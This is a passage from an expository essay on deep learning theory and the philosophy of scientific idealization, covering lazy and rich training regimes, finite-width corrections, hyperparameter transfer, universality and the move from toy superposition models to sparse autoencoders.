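All three networks end up computing the same function. With the large multiplier, tiny changes in the weights are enough to reach it, and the linearized network is an excellent approximation. Chizat and colleagues named this regime *lazy* in 2019. With the small multiplier, the weights must change much more, and most of what the network learns comes from the term that linearizing drops. Theorists call this regime *rich*.

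Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training a network with 200 neurons and two-dimensional inputs to match a *teacher*, a fixed network with three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the trained network's weights hardly moved, although its loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. The width was the same both times, so width alone does not make training lazy. Simon and colleagues have since reproduced the experiment.

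The same choice comes up when theorists take the width to infinity. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = n⁻ᵖ Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is the nonlinear function, the starting weights are of ordinary size, and the power p is up to the theorist.

If p = ½, each weight has a gradient of about n^(−1/2). The kernel is the sum of the squares of n such gradients, so it stays at about 1. Changing the output by 1 then requires each weight to move by only about n^(−1/2), and the leading omitted term is roughly n^(−1/2) × n × n^(−1) = n^(−1/2). With 10,000 neurons, both the movement of a weight and the omitted term are around 0.01. Both vanish as n grows, so training is lazy.

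If p = 1, the kernel shrinks like 1/n as the width n grows, so theorists multiply the learning rate by n to keep training from stalling. Each weight then moves by about 1 at any width. The leading omitted term is roughly n^(−1) × n × 1 = 1, so it does not vanish, and training remains rich even at infinite width.

"Infinitely wide network" therefore names two different idealizing systems, in Norton's sense. Very wide networks keep their initial features with p = ½ but learn new ones with p = 1. Someone applying a theorem about infinite width to a particular network has to check which scaling its designers used, or measure how far its activations moved during training. Making the network wider will not correct a wrong choice of limit, because the answer will converge on the wrong value.

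### Width and depth together

Real networks are deep as well as wide, and the effect of depth is easiest to calculate in the deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions. With L layers, its output is

f(x) = W_L W_(L−1) ⋯ W₁ x,

where each W is a matrix of weights. The output is linear in x but not in the weights, which multiply one another, so this idealization drops roughly the opposite of what the linearized network drops.

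Let every layer have n neurons, and draw every starting weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n. Suppose that the activations entering a layer have squared norm q (the sum of their squares). Each neuron in the layer then outputs a Gaussian number with variance q/n. The new squared norm is q/n times a sum of n squared standard Gaussians, which has mean n and mean square n² + 2n. So the average squared norm stays at q, but the average of its square becomes q²(1 + 2/n). Layers have independent weights, so these factors multiply:

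E[q_L²] / (E[q_L])² = (1 + 2/n)^L ≈ e^(2L/n).

This ratio, the normalized second moment, would be exactly 1 if every randomly initialized network gave an output of the same size.

| Depth L | Width n | L/n | Normalized second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.24 |

The two middle rows agree to two decimal places because they have the same L/n, even though their depths and widths differ tenfold. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer behaves much like an infinitely wide one at 10 layers, but noticeably less so at 100. Even a value of 1.02 is less negligible than it looks, because it means that the squared norm has a variance of 0.02 times its squared mean across random starts, or a standard deviation of 14% of the mean. At L = n = 100, the standard deviation is 2.5 times the mean.

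If the width n goes to infinity before the depth L, (1 + 2/n)^L becomes 1 for any fixed depth and stays at 1 as layers are added. If the depth goes first, the ratio becomes infinite for any fixed width and stays infinite as the width grows. If both grow with L/n fixed at r, the ratio approaches e^(2r), which can be any number from 1 upward. An "infinitely wide and infinitely deep linear network" therefore has no definite second moment until we specify how the width and depth go to infinity.

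*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives the whole distribution of the network's output. At fixed depth, the output of a very wide linear network is Gaussian. When depth grows in proportion to width, the output is a Gaussian number multiplied by an independent log-normal one (a number whose logarithm is Gaussian). When depth L equals width n, the squared multiplier has a mean of 1 but a median of e^(−1), or about 0.37. Most networks therefore give smaller outputs than average, and a few give very large ones.

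How soon the infinite-width picture fails also depends on the observable. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a book based on research with Boris Hanin, the m-th moment grows like e^(m(m−1)L/n). In the mildest case in the table, a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the second moment exceeds its infinite-width value by 2%, but the tenth is about 2.4 times its infinite-width value and the twentieth about 43 times. High moments depend mostly on rare, extreme networks, so the infinite-width picture needs a much smaller L/n to describe those than to describe typical ones. Roberts and Yaida point out that even the exponential formula fails for high enough moments of any finite network.

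### Adding finite-width corrections

Roberts and Yaida explicitly commit to the Galilean program. They treat infinite width only as a starting point and want every idealized model "perturbed until" it corresponds to a real one. Their method expands quantities in powers of 1/n. For the deep linear network, the normalized second moment is 1 at infinite width, and the first correction is 2L/n.

At L = 10 and n = 1,000 this gives 1.02, which is right. At L = 10 and n = 100 it gives 1.20, against a true value of 1.22. At L = n = 100 it gives 3, against 7.24. Adding terms helps in that last case, but getting within 2% requires going to fifth order. The terms are simple here because the exact solution is already known. In a nonlinear network each further order is a long calculation, so going to fifth order is not practical. As L/n grows, the infinite-width answer therefore becomes both less accurate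 and harder to correct.

The corrections also restore statistical dependence between neurons in the same layer and non-Gaussian outputs, both of which disappear at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida note that in the strict limit, depth has no effect on the output distribution of a deep linear network, which is the same as that of a one-layer network. They argue that finite-width effects allow networks to learn representations, and that this ability grows with depth until the fluctuations dominate. Their argument holds for the scaling they use, whose infinite-width limit is lazy. With the rich scaling, networks learn features at infinite width too.

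Roberts and Yaida also extend the L/n result to nonlinear activation functions, provided that the variance of the starting weights is chosen well. In the linear network, for example, a variance of 1.1/n instead of 1/n would multiply the average squared norm by about 14,000 over 100 layers, and 0.9/n would shrink it to less than 0.003% of its original value.

But the result does not carry over to every architecture. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the depth-to-width ratio acts as an effective depth in plain networks, where each layer replaces the activations of the one before. In a residual network, such as a transformer, each layer adds to a running list instead. Suppose that each layer of a linear residual network adds its contribution multiplied by 1/√L:

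h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + L^(−1/2) W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1).

Repeating the calculation gives a normalized second moment of about e^(4/n), which does not grow with depth. At L = n = 100 it is 1.04, compared with 7.24 for the plain network, so a warning based on L/n alone would be wrong here.

Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, ask whether this good behavior survives training. Earlier work established it only for random weights, before training makes the layers depend on one another. They find that after one ordinary training step, nearly all networks of large width and depth give almost the same output, whichever dimension grew faster. The limits do not agree for the average squared output, which goes to infinity with depth at any fixed width because a vanishing fraction of networks receive enormous updates.

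The problem goes away with gradient clipping, a common technique that caps the size of each update. Zhang and Hayou prove that the root-mean-square difference from the limit is then at most

C_T (n^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2))

through T training steps. This is the kind of guarantee a Galilean defense ought to aim for, since it bounds the error and names the conditions. It also has a price. Halving the bound takes four times the width and four times the depth, and the constant C_T depends on the number of steps, so the bound cannot be read as covering training of unlimited length. The networks are linear, and the theorem would need a new proof for a transformer.

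The number of training examples, like depth, can grow in proportion to width. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies this case in Bayesian networks, which average over many settings of the weights according to how well each fits the data. Their accuracy on new inputs can differ strongly from the infinite-width prediction. For plain, fully connected networks, multiplying the kernel by a single number accounts for the difference to a first approximation. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, need a more structured correction, and their average predictions can also shift. The paper suggests that the ratio of examples to width may organize the theory better than the division into lazy and rich regimes.

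### The Discretization Hypothesis

These calculations are part of a broader program that Simon and colleagues call *learning mechanics*. They want a mathematical theory of training that makes testable predictions about coarse quantities such as the loss, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They also want to state explicitly where the theory breaks down, and they expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

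Much of the program rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*, which they say nobody has yet made precise or proved. The hypothesis is that practical networks are finite approximations to infinite ones. An engineer predicting how heat spreads through a metal bar makes a similar approximation by dividing the bar into small segments and computing a temperature for each. Finer segments take more computation but bring the answer closer to that of the continuous bar. A network's width and depth play the role of the number of segments, so if the hypothesis is right, finite size reduces computing costs and typically makes performance worse.

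They say that a general benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis if nobody could get that benefit in any other way. Feature learning once looked like such a benefit, because finite networks have it and the lazy limit lacks it. But infinitely wide networks in the rich limit learn features too. The hypothesis survived this challenge, though it is hard to refute, because a critic has to rule out every other way of getting the benefit, including limits that theorists have not invented yet.

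The hypothesis is also mainly about performance, and a finite network could perform like a slightly worse infinite one but work differently inside. Superposition is a possible example, because it results from a shortage of dimensions that would disappear in a limit with infinite width and finitely many features.

Some limits remove the variable being studied. The loss of large language models falls predictably as they get bigger, and companies use this pattern to plan training runs. If a theorist fixes the amount of data and makes the network infinitely large, the loss can no longer depend on model size. Simon and colleagues therefore expect that explaining the pattern will require limits in which data and model size grow together.

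### Transferring hyperparameters from small to large models

The study of infinite width has had one clear practical success, which is helping engineers choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that are chosen before training rather than adjusted by it. Engineers can find good values for a small network by trial and error, but doing the same for the largest networks takes too much computation.

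Yang and colleagues approached the problem by writing each hyperparameter as a constant times a power of the width, for example

η = η₀ · (width)^c.

They then asked which powers keep training from stalling or blowing up as the width goes to infinity. Every acceptable choice leads to either lazy or rich behavior. Because most tasks need feature learning, they chose the scaling that gives the rich limit, which they call the *maximal update parameterization*, or μP. With the powers fixed, engineers can tune the remaining constants, such as η₀, on a small network and reuse them on a large one.

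In a test on transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell steadily with width under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP. A learning rate tuned on narrow networks therefore also worked for wide ones under μP.

The theory does not fully explain this result. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed, whereas real models have widths far smaller than the number of examples they train on. A proof that the best learning rate settles as width grows also doesn't show whether it has settled by a width of 500 or 500,000, and the method is useful only because it settles early. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that a few summary statistics of the network stabilize quickly under μP and roughly determine the best hyperparameters, which would provide part of the missing explanation.

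The method also tolerates small errors, because learning rates close to the best one give almost the same loss. This makes hyperparameter transfer a good use of an approximate theory but a weak test of its other predictions. An engineer who has seen it work can reasonably expect a good learning rate for the next, larger model, but has learned almost nothing about which features that model will contain or which requests it will refuse.

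### Does putting things back mean reversing the steps?

Some philosophers doubt that the Galilean defense describes what scientists do. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) question the assumption that scientists get a model by removing complications from the real world and could in principle put them back one at a time. They argue that scientists often start from a simple model and build on it, and that models are much less flexible than this assumption implies. Making a model more realistic may mean rearranging its parts, changing its mathematics, giving abstract concepts a concrete meaning, or fitting it to a particular situation. Knuuttila and Morgan regard this as creative work rather than a reversal of the original idealization.

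The linearized network comes about as close as science gets to the picture Knuuttila and Morgan reject. Theorists started from the full network, know every term they dropped, and can restore the next one. The deep linear network fits Knuuttila and Morgan's account better. Its solution relies on the layers multiplying together into a single matrix, which they no longer do once the nonlinear functions are restored. Roberts and Yaida had to derive new equations for the nonlinear case, although L/n appeared again in the result.

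Theorists often assume that training takes infinitely small steps, as in the kernel calculation above. Finite steps introduce a stability threshold that the idealized equation lacks. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows if λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and at a curvature of 21 each step overshoots and ends up 10% further away on the other side. When Cohen and colleagues trained ordinary networks on all their data at once, the largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the weights oscillated. Theorists eventually recovered this behavior by averaging over the oscillations, which adds a penalty on curvature to the original equation. The corrected equation matches whole training runs of realistic networks, but finding it took observation and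 new ideas.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, answer the objection with cases from physics. They agree that nobody can restore everything, since no scientist has a complete description of the world to return to. But they deny that justification requires it. It is enough to show that a model comes close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. They describe three ways to do this:

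- *Within a family of models*, scientists vary a parameter. Physicists can recover the ideal gas law, for example, by shrinking the extra constants in a more realistic gas equation to zero.
- *Between families*, scientists look for the same feature in models built on different assumptions. Physicists first found singularities in black holes that were perfectly symmetrical, and later proved that they occur without the symmetry.
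- *Against measurements*, scientists track whether refinements shrink the gap between prediction and observation. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. Clairaut carried the calculation to second order, and the discrepancy disappeared.

Each of these has a counterpart in the theory of networks. Increasing the width in the lazy scaling is a test within a family, the return of L/n in nonlinear networks is a similarity between families, and hyperparameter transfer relies mostly on measurement. Luo and Chua also acknowledge that varying a parameter can fail. For example, as the cosmological constant shrinks to zero, the energy of spacetime does not smoothly approach its value in flat spacetime. The plain deep linear network has a comparable problem when its depth goes to infinity before its width.

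Luo and Chua have the better argument about justification, at least for networks. Knuuttila and Morgan are right that restoring an omission is seldom a simple reversal, but a correction that took ingenuity to find can still show how large the original error was. The weaker standard leaves more to judgment, because people can disagree about which respects matter and how close is close enough. Physicists faced this problem with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. It predicted a basic constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, and refinements improved the agreement further, but discrepancies in other settings persisted until physicists gave the model up. Network theorists are better placed to discover such failures early, because they can train another network and measure it. The exception is the very largest models, where training even one more for a test may cost too much. Those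 are also the models for which engineers rely most on extrapolating from smaller ones.

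## Showing that the omitted details do not matter

A theorist can defend a model of an infinitely wide network by restoring the terms it omits, because a series of corrections connects it to the real, finite network. Many simplified models have no such series, so their users have to argue that the differences between the model and the target don't affect the behavior they want to explain. Physicists have made this argument successfully for models that look nothing like the systems they describe, but philosophers still disagree about why it works.

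### Fluids on a grid

The *lattice gas automaton* is a model of a moving fluid. Its particles travel along a hexagonal grid in only six directions. At each tick, every particle moves to the next node. If the momenta of the particles that meet there add up to zero, they collide and their directions turn by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles and steps, the motion averaged over small regions closely resembles that of a real fluid. In a pipe, it has the right parabolic velocity profile, fastest in the middle and slower toward the walls.

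In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) use cases like this to attack the idea that a model explains by sharing features with its target. They think the lattice gas explains fluid behavior because of a separate argument that a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale despite small-scale differences. For fluids, that argument uses renormalization, a procedure that repeatedly averages out fine detail. Systems that the procedure takes to the same end point form a *universality class*. Water and the lattice gas both belong to a class in which particles influence only their neighbors, the number of particles and the total momentum stay constant, and the large-scale behavior is the same in every direction. Batterman and Rice think an explanation should go beyond listing these properties and show why they are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why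 such different systems share them.

Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, replies that this account risks becoming a version of the one it opposes. If renormalization takes water and the lattice gas to the same end point, then they have that feature in common. Lange adds that if belonging to the same class allowed the lattice gas to explain water, it should also allow water to explain the lattice gas, and scientists never explain in that direction. Lange also denies that an explanation has to account for its own starting points. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has the symmetry.

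McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, defends Batterman and Rice by changing what needs explaining. On this reading, the averaging argument explains why the lattice gas and the water show the same pattern, and neither system explains the other. Without that argument, the resemblance could be a coincidence that does not hold in the next application.

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, sides with Lange and adds that renormalization shows *that* the details are irrelevant but not *why*. Similarly, the cerebellum seems irrelevant to consciousness even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this does not explain why. Povich also describes fluids outside the class, such as liquid crystals. Their particles are often rod-shaped and favor one direction, which breaks the symmetry, so the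 ordinary flow equations need an extra term. A physicist can find out whether a particular fluid belongs to the class only by studying that fluid.

Lange and Povich seem right that the shared features provide the explanation, since the lattice gas is not a good model of a fluid that lacks any one of them. But Batterman and Rice are right that a list of shared features doesn't justify ignoring everything else. A user of the model also needs a demonstration that nothing else matters.

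### Models that distort as wholes

In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice argues that the accurate part of a model often cannot be separated from the false part. The minimalist defense assumes that it can, as does the rest of what Rice calls the standard view. Rice's example is a model of eiders, ducks that dive for mussels. The model divides a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step a duck can dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice, and the model finds the sequence that gains the most energy. It explains why eiders often dive most when strong currents make diving least rewarding. This pattern is a sensible compromise between the energy used in diving, the speed of digestion and the timing of the tides.

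Models of this type usually assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction and constant selection pressures. These assumptions misrepresent natural selection, the process that is supposed to have produced the behavior. Modelers can't just remove them, because the mathematics that yields the prediction depends on them. Rice concludes that such models distort their targets as wholes, and that scientists can justify using them by showing that model and target belong to the same universality class, which can be as small as one model and one target.

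That last concession weakens the proposal. If a class has only two members, saying that the model and its target share it means little more than that the model gets the behavior right, so it cannot be evidence that the model does. In the eider case, the evidence came from watching ducks, whose dives matched the full model better than models based only on the time available or only on the profit from each dive.

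Rice's description fits the deep linear network well, because the model can be solved only without the nonlinear functions, so a theorist can't treat their absence as a separate, harmless error. To use the model to explain ordinary networks, a theorist needs evidence that varied networks behave the same way and a reason why their differences don't affect that behavior. Without the reason, the next network might be an exception. The theorist still needs the evidence, because the reason may depend on conditions that real networks don't meet.

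### Why a linear network learns strong components first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derive the order of learning in deep linear networks by splitting the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs into components,

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component links an input pattern v to an output pattern u with a strength s. Under the conditions described earlier, the components never interact, and the network's strength a on each one follows the two-weight network's equation,

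da/dt = 2a(s − a),

so that it reaches half its final value at time

t = (1/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

Strong components outgrow weaker ones because of the factor a in the growth equation. Each layer's update is proportional to the other layer's weight, so a component at first grows exponentially, at a rate of about 2s.

A one-layer network lacks that factor and follows da/dt = s − a. The table compares the two networks from a starting strength of a₀ = 0.01.

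| Network | Time to half strength, s = 4 | Time to half strength, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| One layer | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The order therefore comes from depth, not from the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which uses linear modules to analyze networks with ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative sums), likewise notes that adding a hidden layer to a linear network changes how it learns but not what it can represent.

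The equation also shows that the exact starting strengths hardly matter, because they affect the finishing time only through a logarithm. For the component of strength 4 to finish after the component of strength 1, it would have to start about 240,000 times smaller. This is a good example of an irrelevance argument because it explains why a detail can vary without changing the order, and how far.

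### Do nonlinear networks share the order, and for the same reason?

Saxe and colleagues also tested their formula on a nonlinear network. The task had 32 uncorrelated inputs, each paired with a list of 1,000 features. They generated the features from a branching tree with five levels, somewhat as species inherit traits, so broad distinctions were stronger components than fine ones. They trained a linear network from small random weights, and another whose hidden neurons applied the S-shaped function tanh. The formula approximated both reasonably well, although the tanh function and competition between components delayed learning. They warned that the nonlinear network's agreement with the formula was "likely to be problem dependent".

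We should expect agreement in this case because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997. A tanh network with tiny starting weights is therefore nearly linear early on, when strong components get ahead. The same argument fails for ReLU, which bends at zero. Shrinking its input by any factor shrinks its output by the same factor and leaves the bend in place. Agreement with a tanh network is therefore weak evidence of agreement with a ReLU network, even though both are nonlinear.

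Some tasks also contain components that the linear theory cannot see. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is

y = 0.5x₁ + 2x₁x₂.

The product term is four times as large as the other term, but it is uncorrelated with each input. Its strength in the linear theory is therefore zero, and a linear network never learns it. A nonlinear network can learn it, but the theory doesn't predict when. "Strong before weak" thus applies to linear correlations and doesn't automatically extend to everything a network learns.

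Even if a nonlinear network learns strong components first, it might do so for another reason. The linearized networks discussed earlier also learn some patterns long before others, at rates set by the kernel. But a pattern's strength in the target doesn't affect the timing, because doubling it doubles both the amount to learn and the speed of learning.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could keep the inputs fixed, raise the strength of one component from 1 to 2, and train again. This change shortens the time to half strength from 2.30 to 1.32 in the two-layer linear network, but has no effect on it in a linearized network with an initial output near zero. If the timing hardly changed in a nonlinear network, that network would learn components in the same order as the deep linear network but for a different reason, and predictions based on the deep linear network about stronger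 or weaker targets would be wrong.

Simon and colleagues collect several results that support a wider version of the explanation. In analyses of solvable models, small starting weights, greater depth and noisier training steps all strengthen the tendency to learn some components of a task before others. Experimenters can vary these three factors, which is more useful than observing the same order again in a standard network.

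Trained networks tend to fit their data with simple functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) recounts how experiments on untrained networks showed that the architecture alone can explain this *simplicity bias*, which many researchers had credited to the training procedure. The ReLU activation function seems critical to it. The paper also fitted new activation functions to particular datasets and improved results on tasks where the bias is harmful. So the activation function, which the deep linear network leaves out, can strongly affect which functions a network is biased toward. This rules out using simple final functions as evidence for the account of learning order, though it does not refute that account.

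### A result that carries over for a known reason

One property of the deep linear network does carry over to many nonlinear networks, and theorists know why. Write w₁ and w₂ for the weights of the two-weight network. Training with tiny steps follows

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂).

Multiplying the first equation by w₁ and the second by w₂ gives the same right-hand side, so w₁² − w₂² never changes. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry rather than to the network's linearity. Multiplying w₁ by a constant and dividing w₂ by the same constant leaves the network's output, and therefore its loss, unchanged.

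Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by that constant cancels the change. This symmetry implies a conserved quantity, the squared length of the neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. We can be confident of this without checking every ReLU network because the argument uses only the symmetry. The argument does not extend to tanh neurons, because doubling a tanh neuron's input does not double its output.

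Real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation slightly. In the two-weight network, a step of size η multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²(s − w₁w₂)². With η = 0.01 and an error of 1, the quantity shrinks by 0.01% per step. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have found similar conserved quantities for other symmetries, including those of attention units, and can predict how noisy training weakly breaks them. No comparably general result yet supports the account of learning order.

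### Different networks that produce the same images

Researchers have more evidence of universality than explanations for it. One example comes from *diffusion models*, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Simon and colleagues report an experiment by Huijie Zhang and colleagues (2024) on three such models. Two used a UNet, a convolutional network, and the third used a transformer. Given the same noise, all three produced nearly identical images.

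This agreement could simply reflect memorization. Training penalizes the squared difference between the clean image and the network's estimate. On a finite training set, a single function minimizes that penalty. Its output is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. Any two networks flexible enough to reach this minimum would agree, but they would only reproduce training images.

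Kadkhodaie and colleagues ruled this out in 2024 by training pairs of networks on non-overlapping collections of faces. With small collections, each network reproduced its own training images. With 100,000 faces each, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same new face. Their agreement must come from the statistics the collections share and from the networks' shared way of generalizing. Simon and colleagues cite work that partly explains this. Theories that assume networks favor local structure and adapt to the geometry of images make accurate quantitative predictions about diffusion models.

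Together, the two experiments make a fairly strong case for universality, but only for the images that networks produce after training on plenty of similar data. Two networks could turn noise into the same face by different internal steps, so researchers who want to transfer an explanation of those steps from one network to the other need to compare the internals as well.

### Do representations converge?

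In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued that the internal representations of different models are becoming more alike, even between text models and image models. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they found its nearest neighbors in each model's activations and counted how many the two models shared. The overlap increased with the language models' performance and was greater for larger models. They suggested that networks are converging on a shared, "Platonic" representation of the world.

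The highest overlap between language and vision models was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is high. It is above chance, since two unrelated models that each pick ten neighbors from 1,000 items would share about 1% of them, but most of the neighbors still differ.

Other measures give different impressions. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two models' whole tables of similarities between inputs, instead of only the nearest neighbors. Suppose that two representations consist of independent random numbers, with d dimensions each, and that a researcher compares them on n inputs. Their CKA score is then about

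d/(d + n).

With 1,000 inputs, unrelated representations have a similarity score of about 0.09 if they have 100 dimensions and about 0.80 if they have 4,000. A researcher who compared wider and wider models this way could see the score rise steadily even though the models had learned nothing in common.

The apparent convergence of neural networks depends crucially on the measure, according to Simon and colleagues. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for network size in 2026, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbors survived. This is a serious problem for the claim of convergence, because models may increasingly agree about which inputs are closely similar without organizing their knowledge in the same way overall.

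Theorists can explain why different networks learn similar representations in some simple settings. If a network's features are random and fixed, the similarity it computes between two inputs is an average over many features, so by the law of large numbers, wide networks compute nearly the same similarities. In deep linear networks, convergence provably follows from a bias in noisy training. For large models, Simon and colleagues point to evidence that the shared structure comes from the data. If that is right, the data also limit which models converge, so agreement among models trained on ordinary text and photographs would give little reason to expect the same representation in a model trained on something very different.

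### When Gaussian data can replace real data

Theorists often replace real inputs with Gaussian random numbers that have the same means and covariances. In one case this changes nothing at all. For a linear predictor with fixed weights w, the expected squared error is

E(y − w·x)² = E(y²) − 2w·E(yx) + wᵀE(xxᵀ)w.

The error depends on the inputs only through averages of products of two quantities, so any input distribution with the same averages gives the same error. Training complicates this because it makes the weights depend on the particular training examples.

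Several theorems give conditions under which Gaussian inputs can replace a network's features. In 2020, Hong Hu and Yue Lu proved such a result for networks that train only their last layer and leave the other weights random. As the network and the training set grow together, both training error and test error approach those of a linear model with Gaussian inputs. In 2022, Andrea Montanari and Basil Saeed extended the result for training error to a broader class of models that includes linearized two-layer networks. In these cases, a theorist can calculate the errors covered by the theorems from the covariances of the features, without knowing anything else about their distribution.

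The reason is the central limit theorem. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, and a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever the terms' individual distributions. For example, suppose the inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a neuron spreads its weight evenly over 100 of them, the sum, scaled to unit variance, has an average fourth power of 2.98, close to the Gaussian value of 3. If the neuron puts all its weight on one input, the average fourth power is 1, and the Gaussian approximation fails.

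This also suggests that the theorems can fail when a network learns features. Random weights are spread out, and lazy training hardly moves them. Feature learning can concentrate the weights on a few informative directions, and the sums along those directions need not be Gaussian. The theorems are therefore most reliable for networks that do the least feature learning.

The replacement can also make the task impossible. For example, suppose every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one class of inputs, and a standard Gaussian number in the other. Both classes have mean zero, variance one and no correlations. A classifier could tell them apart perfectly by checking whether the coordinates all have absolute value 1. After the replacement, the classes have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than 50%.

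Photographs raise a milder form of the same problem. Simon and colleagues list power-law spectra, sparsity and structure at many scales among the properties natural images share. A Gaussian copy with the same covariances keeps the spectrum but loses the sharp edges, so it looks more like clouds than a photograph. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt found in 2023 that networks trained to classify images rely on means and covariances early in training and use higher-order statistics only later. A theory based on Gaussian copies may therefore describe early training well but get the final error wrong.

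## Checking toy-model findings in large language models

No theorem like the ones for Gaussian inputs connects the toy networks of interpretability research to large language models, so researchers who find a mechanism in a small network have to look for it in a large one. They have done this for three well-known results, about how networks store features, how they add, and how they copy from earlier text. Each result held up in part, and the failures were mostly in inferences that people had drawn from the results.

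### Storing more features than dimensions

For the toy model of superposition, which has to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generated the features artificially. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

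where h has fewer entries than x. Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimizes the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each multiplied by the importance of its feature.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network could store x₁ and always output the average for x₂, or it could store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. If both features are active, at 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, which are both wrong.

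Let p be the probability that a feature is active. The expected error is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and p²/3 for storing both, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7. Sharing cuts the error to about a ninth at p = 0.1 but quadruples it at p = 1.

Larger versions behave the same way. With five features and two dimensions, the network stores only the two most important features if all five are always active. If each feature is inactive 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rarely the features are active.

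The toy model shows that superposition can occur and under what conditions. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features, assumed that features are directions, and made them independent of one another. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so each neuron helps represent several.

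It would also suggest a remedy, because a sparse autoencoder can learn a dictionary with more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and found many features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe this path from hypothesis to toy experiment to practical tool as an attractive model for the field.

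People inferred that superposition was the main reason neurons in large networks looked polysemantic, and that researchers therefore had to replace the neurons with a learned dictionary before they could understand much. The toy experiment could not support either inference.

Bricken and colleagues had already given a counterexample to the first inference. Suppose that four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally common, that each is followed by a different token, and that the network has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires only on A, the network can predict A's token with certainty, but in the other contexts it can do no better than give three tokens equal probability. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors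 the polysemantic neuron, even though the network has merged A and B instead of storing them in separate, overlapping directions.

Superposition can also occur in parts of a model without neurons, such as the residual stream. The stream has no natural coordinates, so there is no reason to expect its individual entries to mean anything, but it can still hold more features than it has dimensions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains the difference between superposition and polysemanticity.

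### Late-2026 findings about neurons

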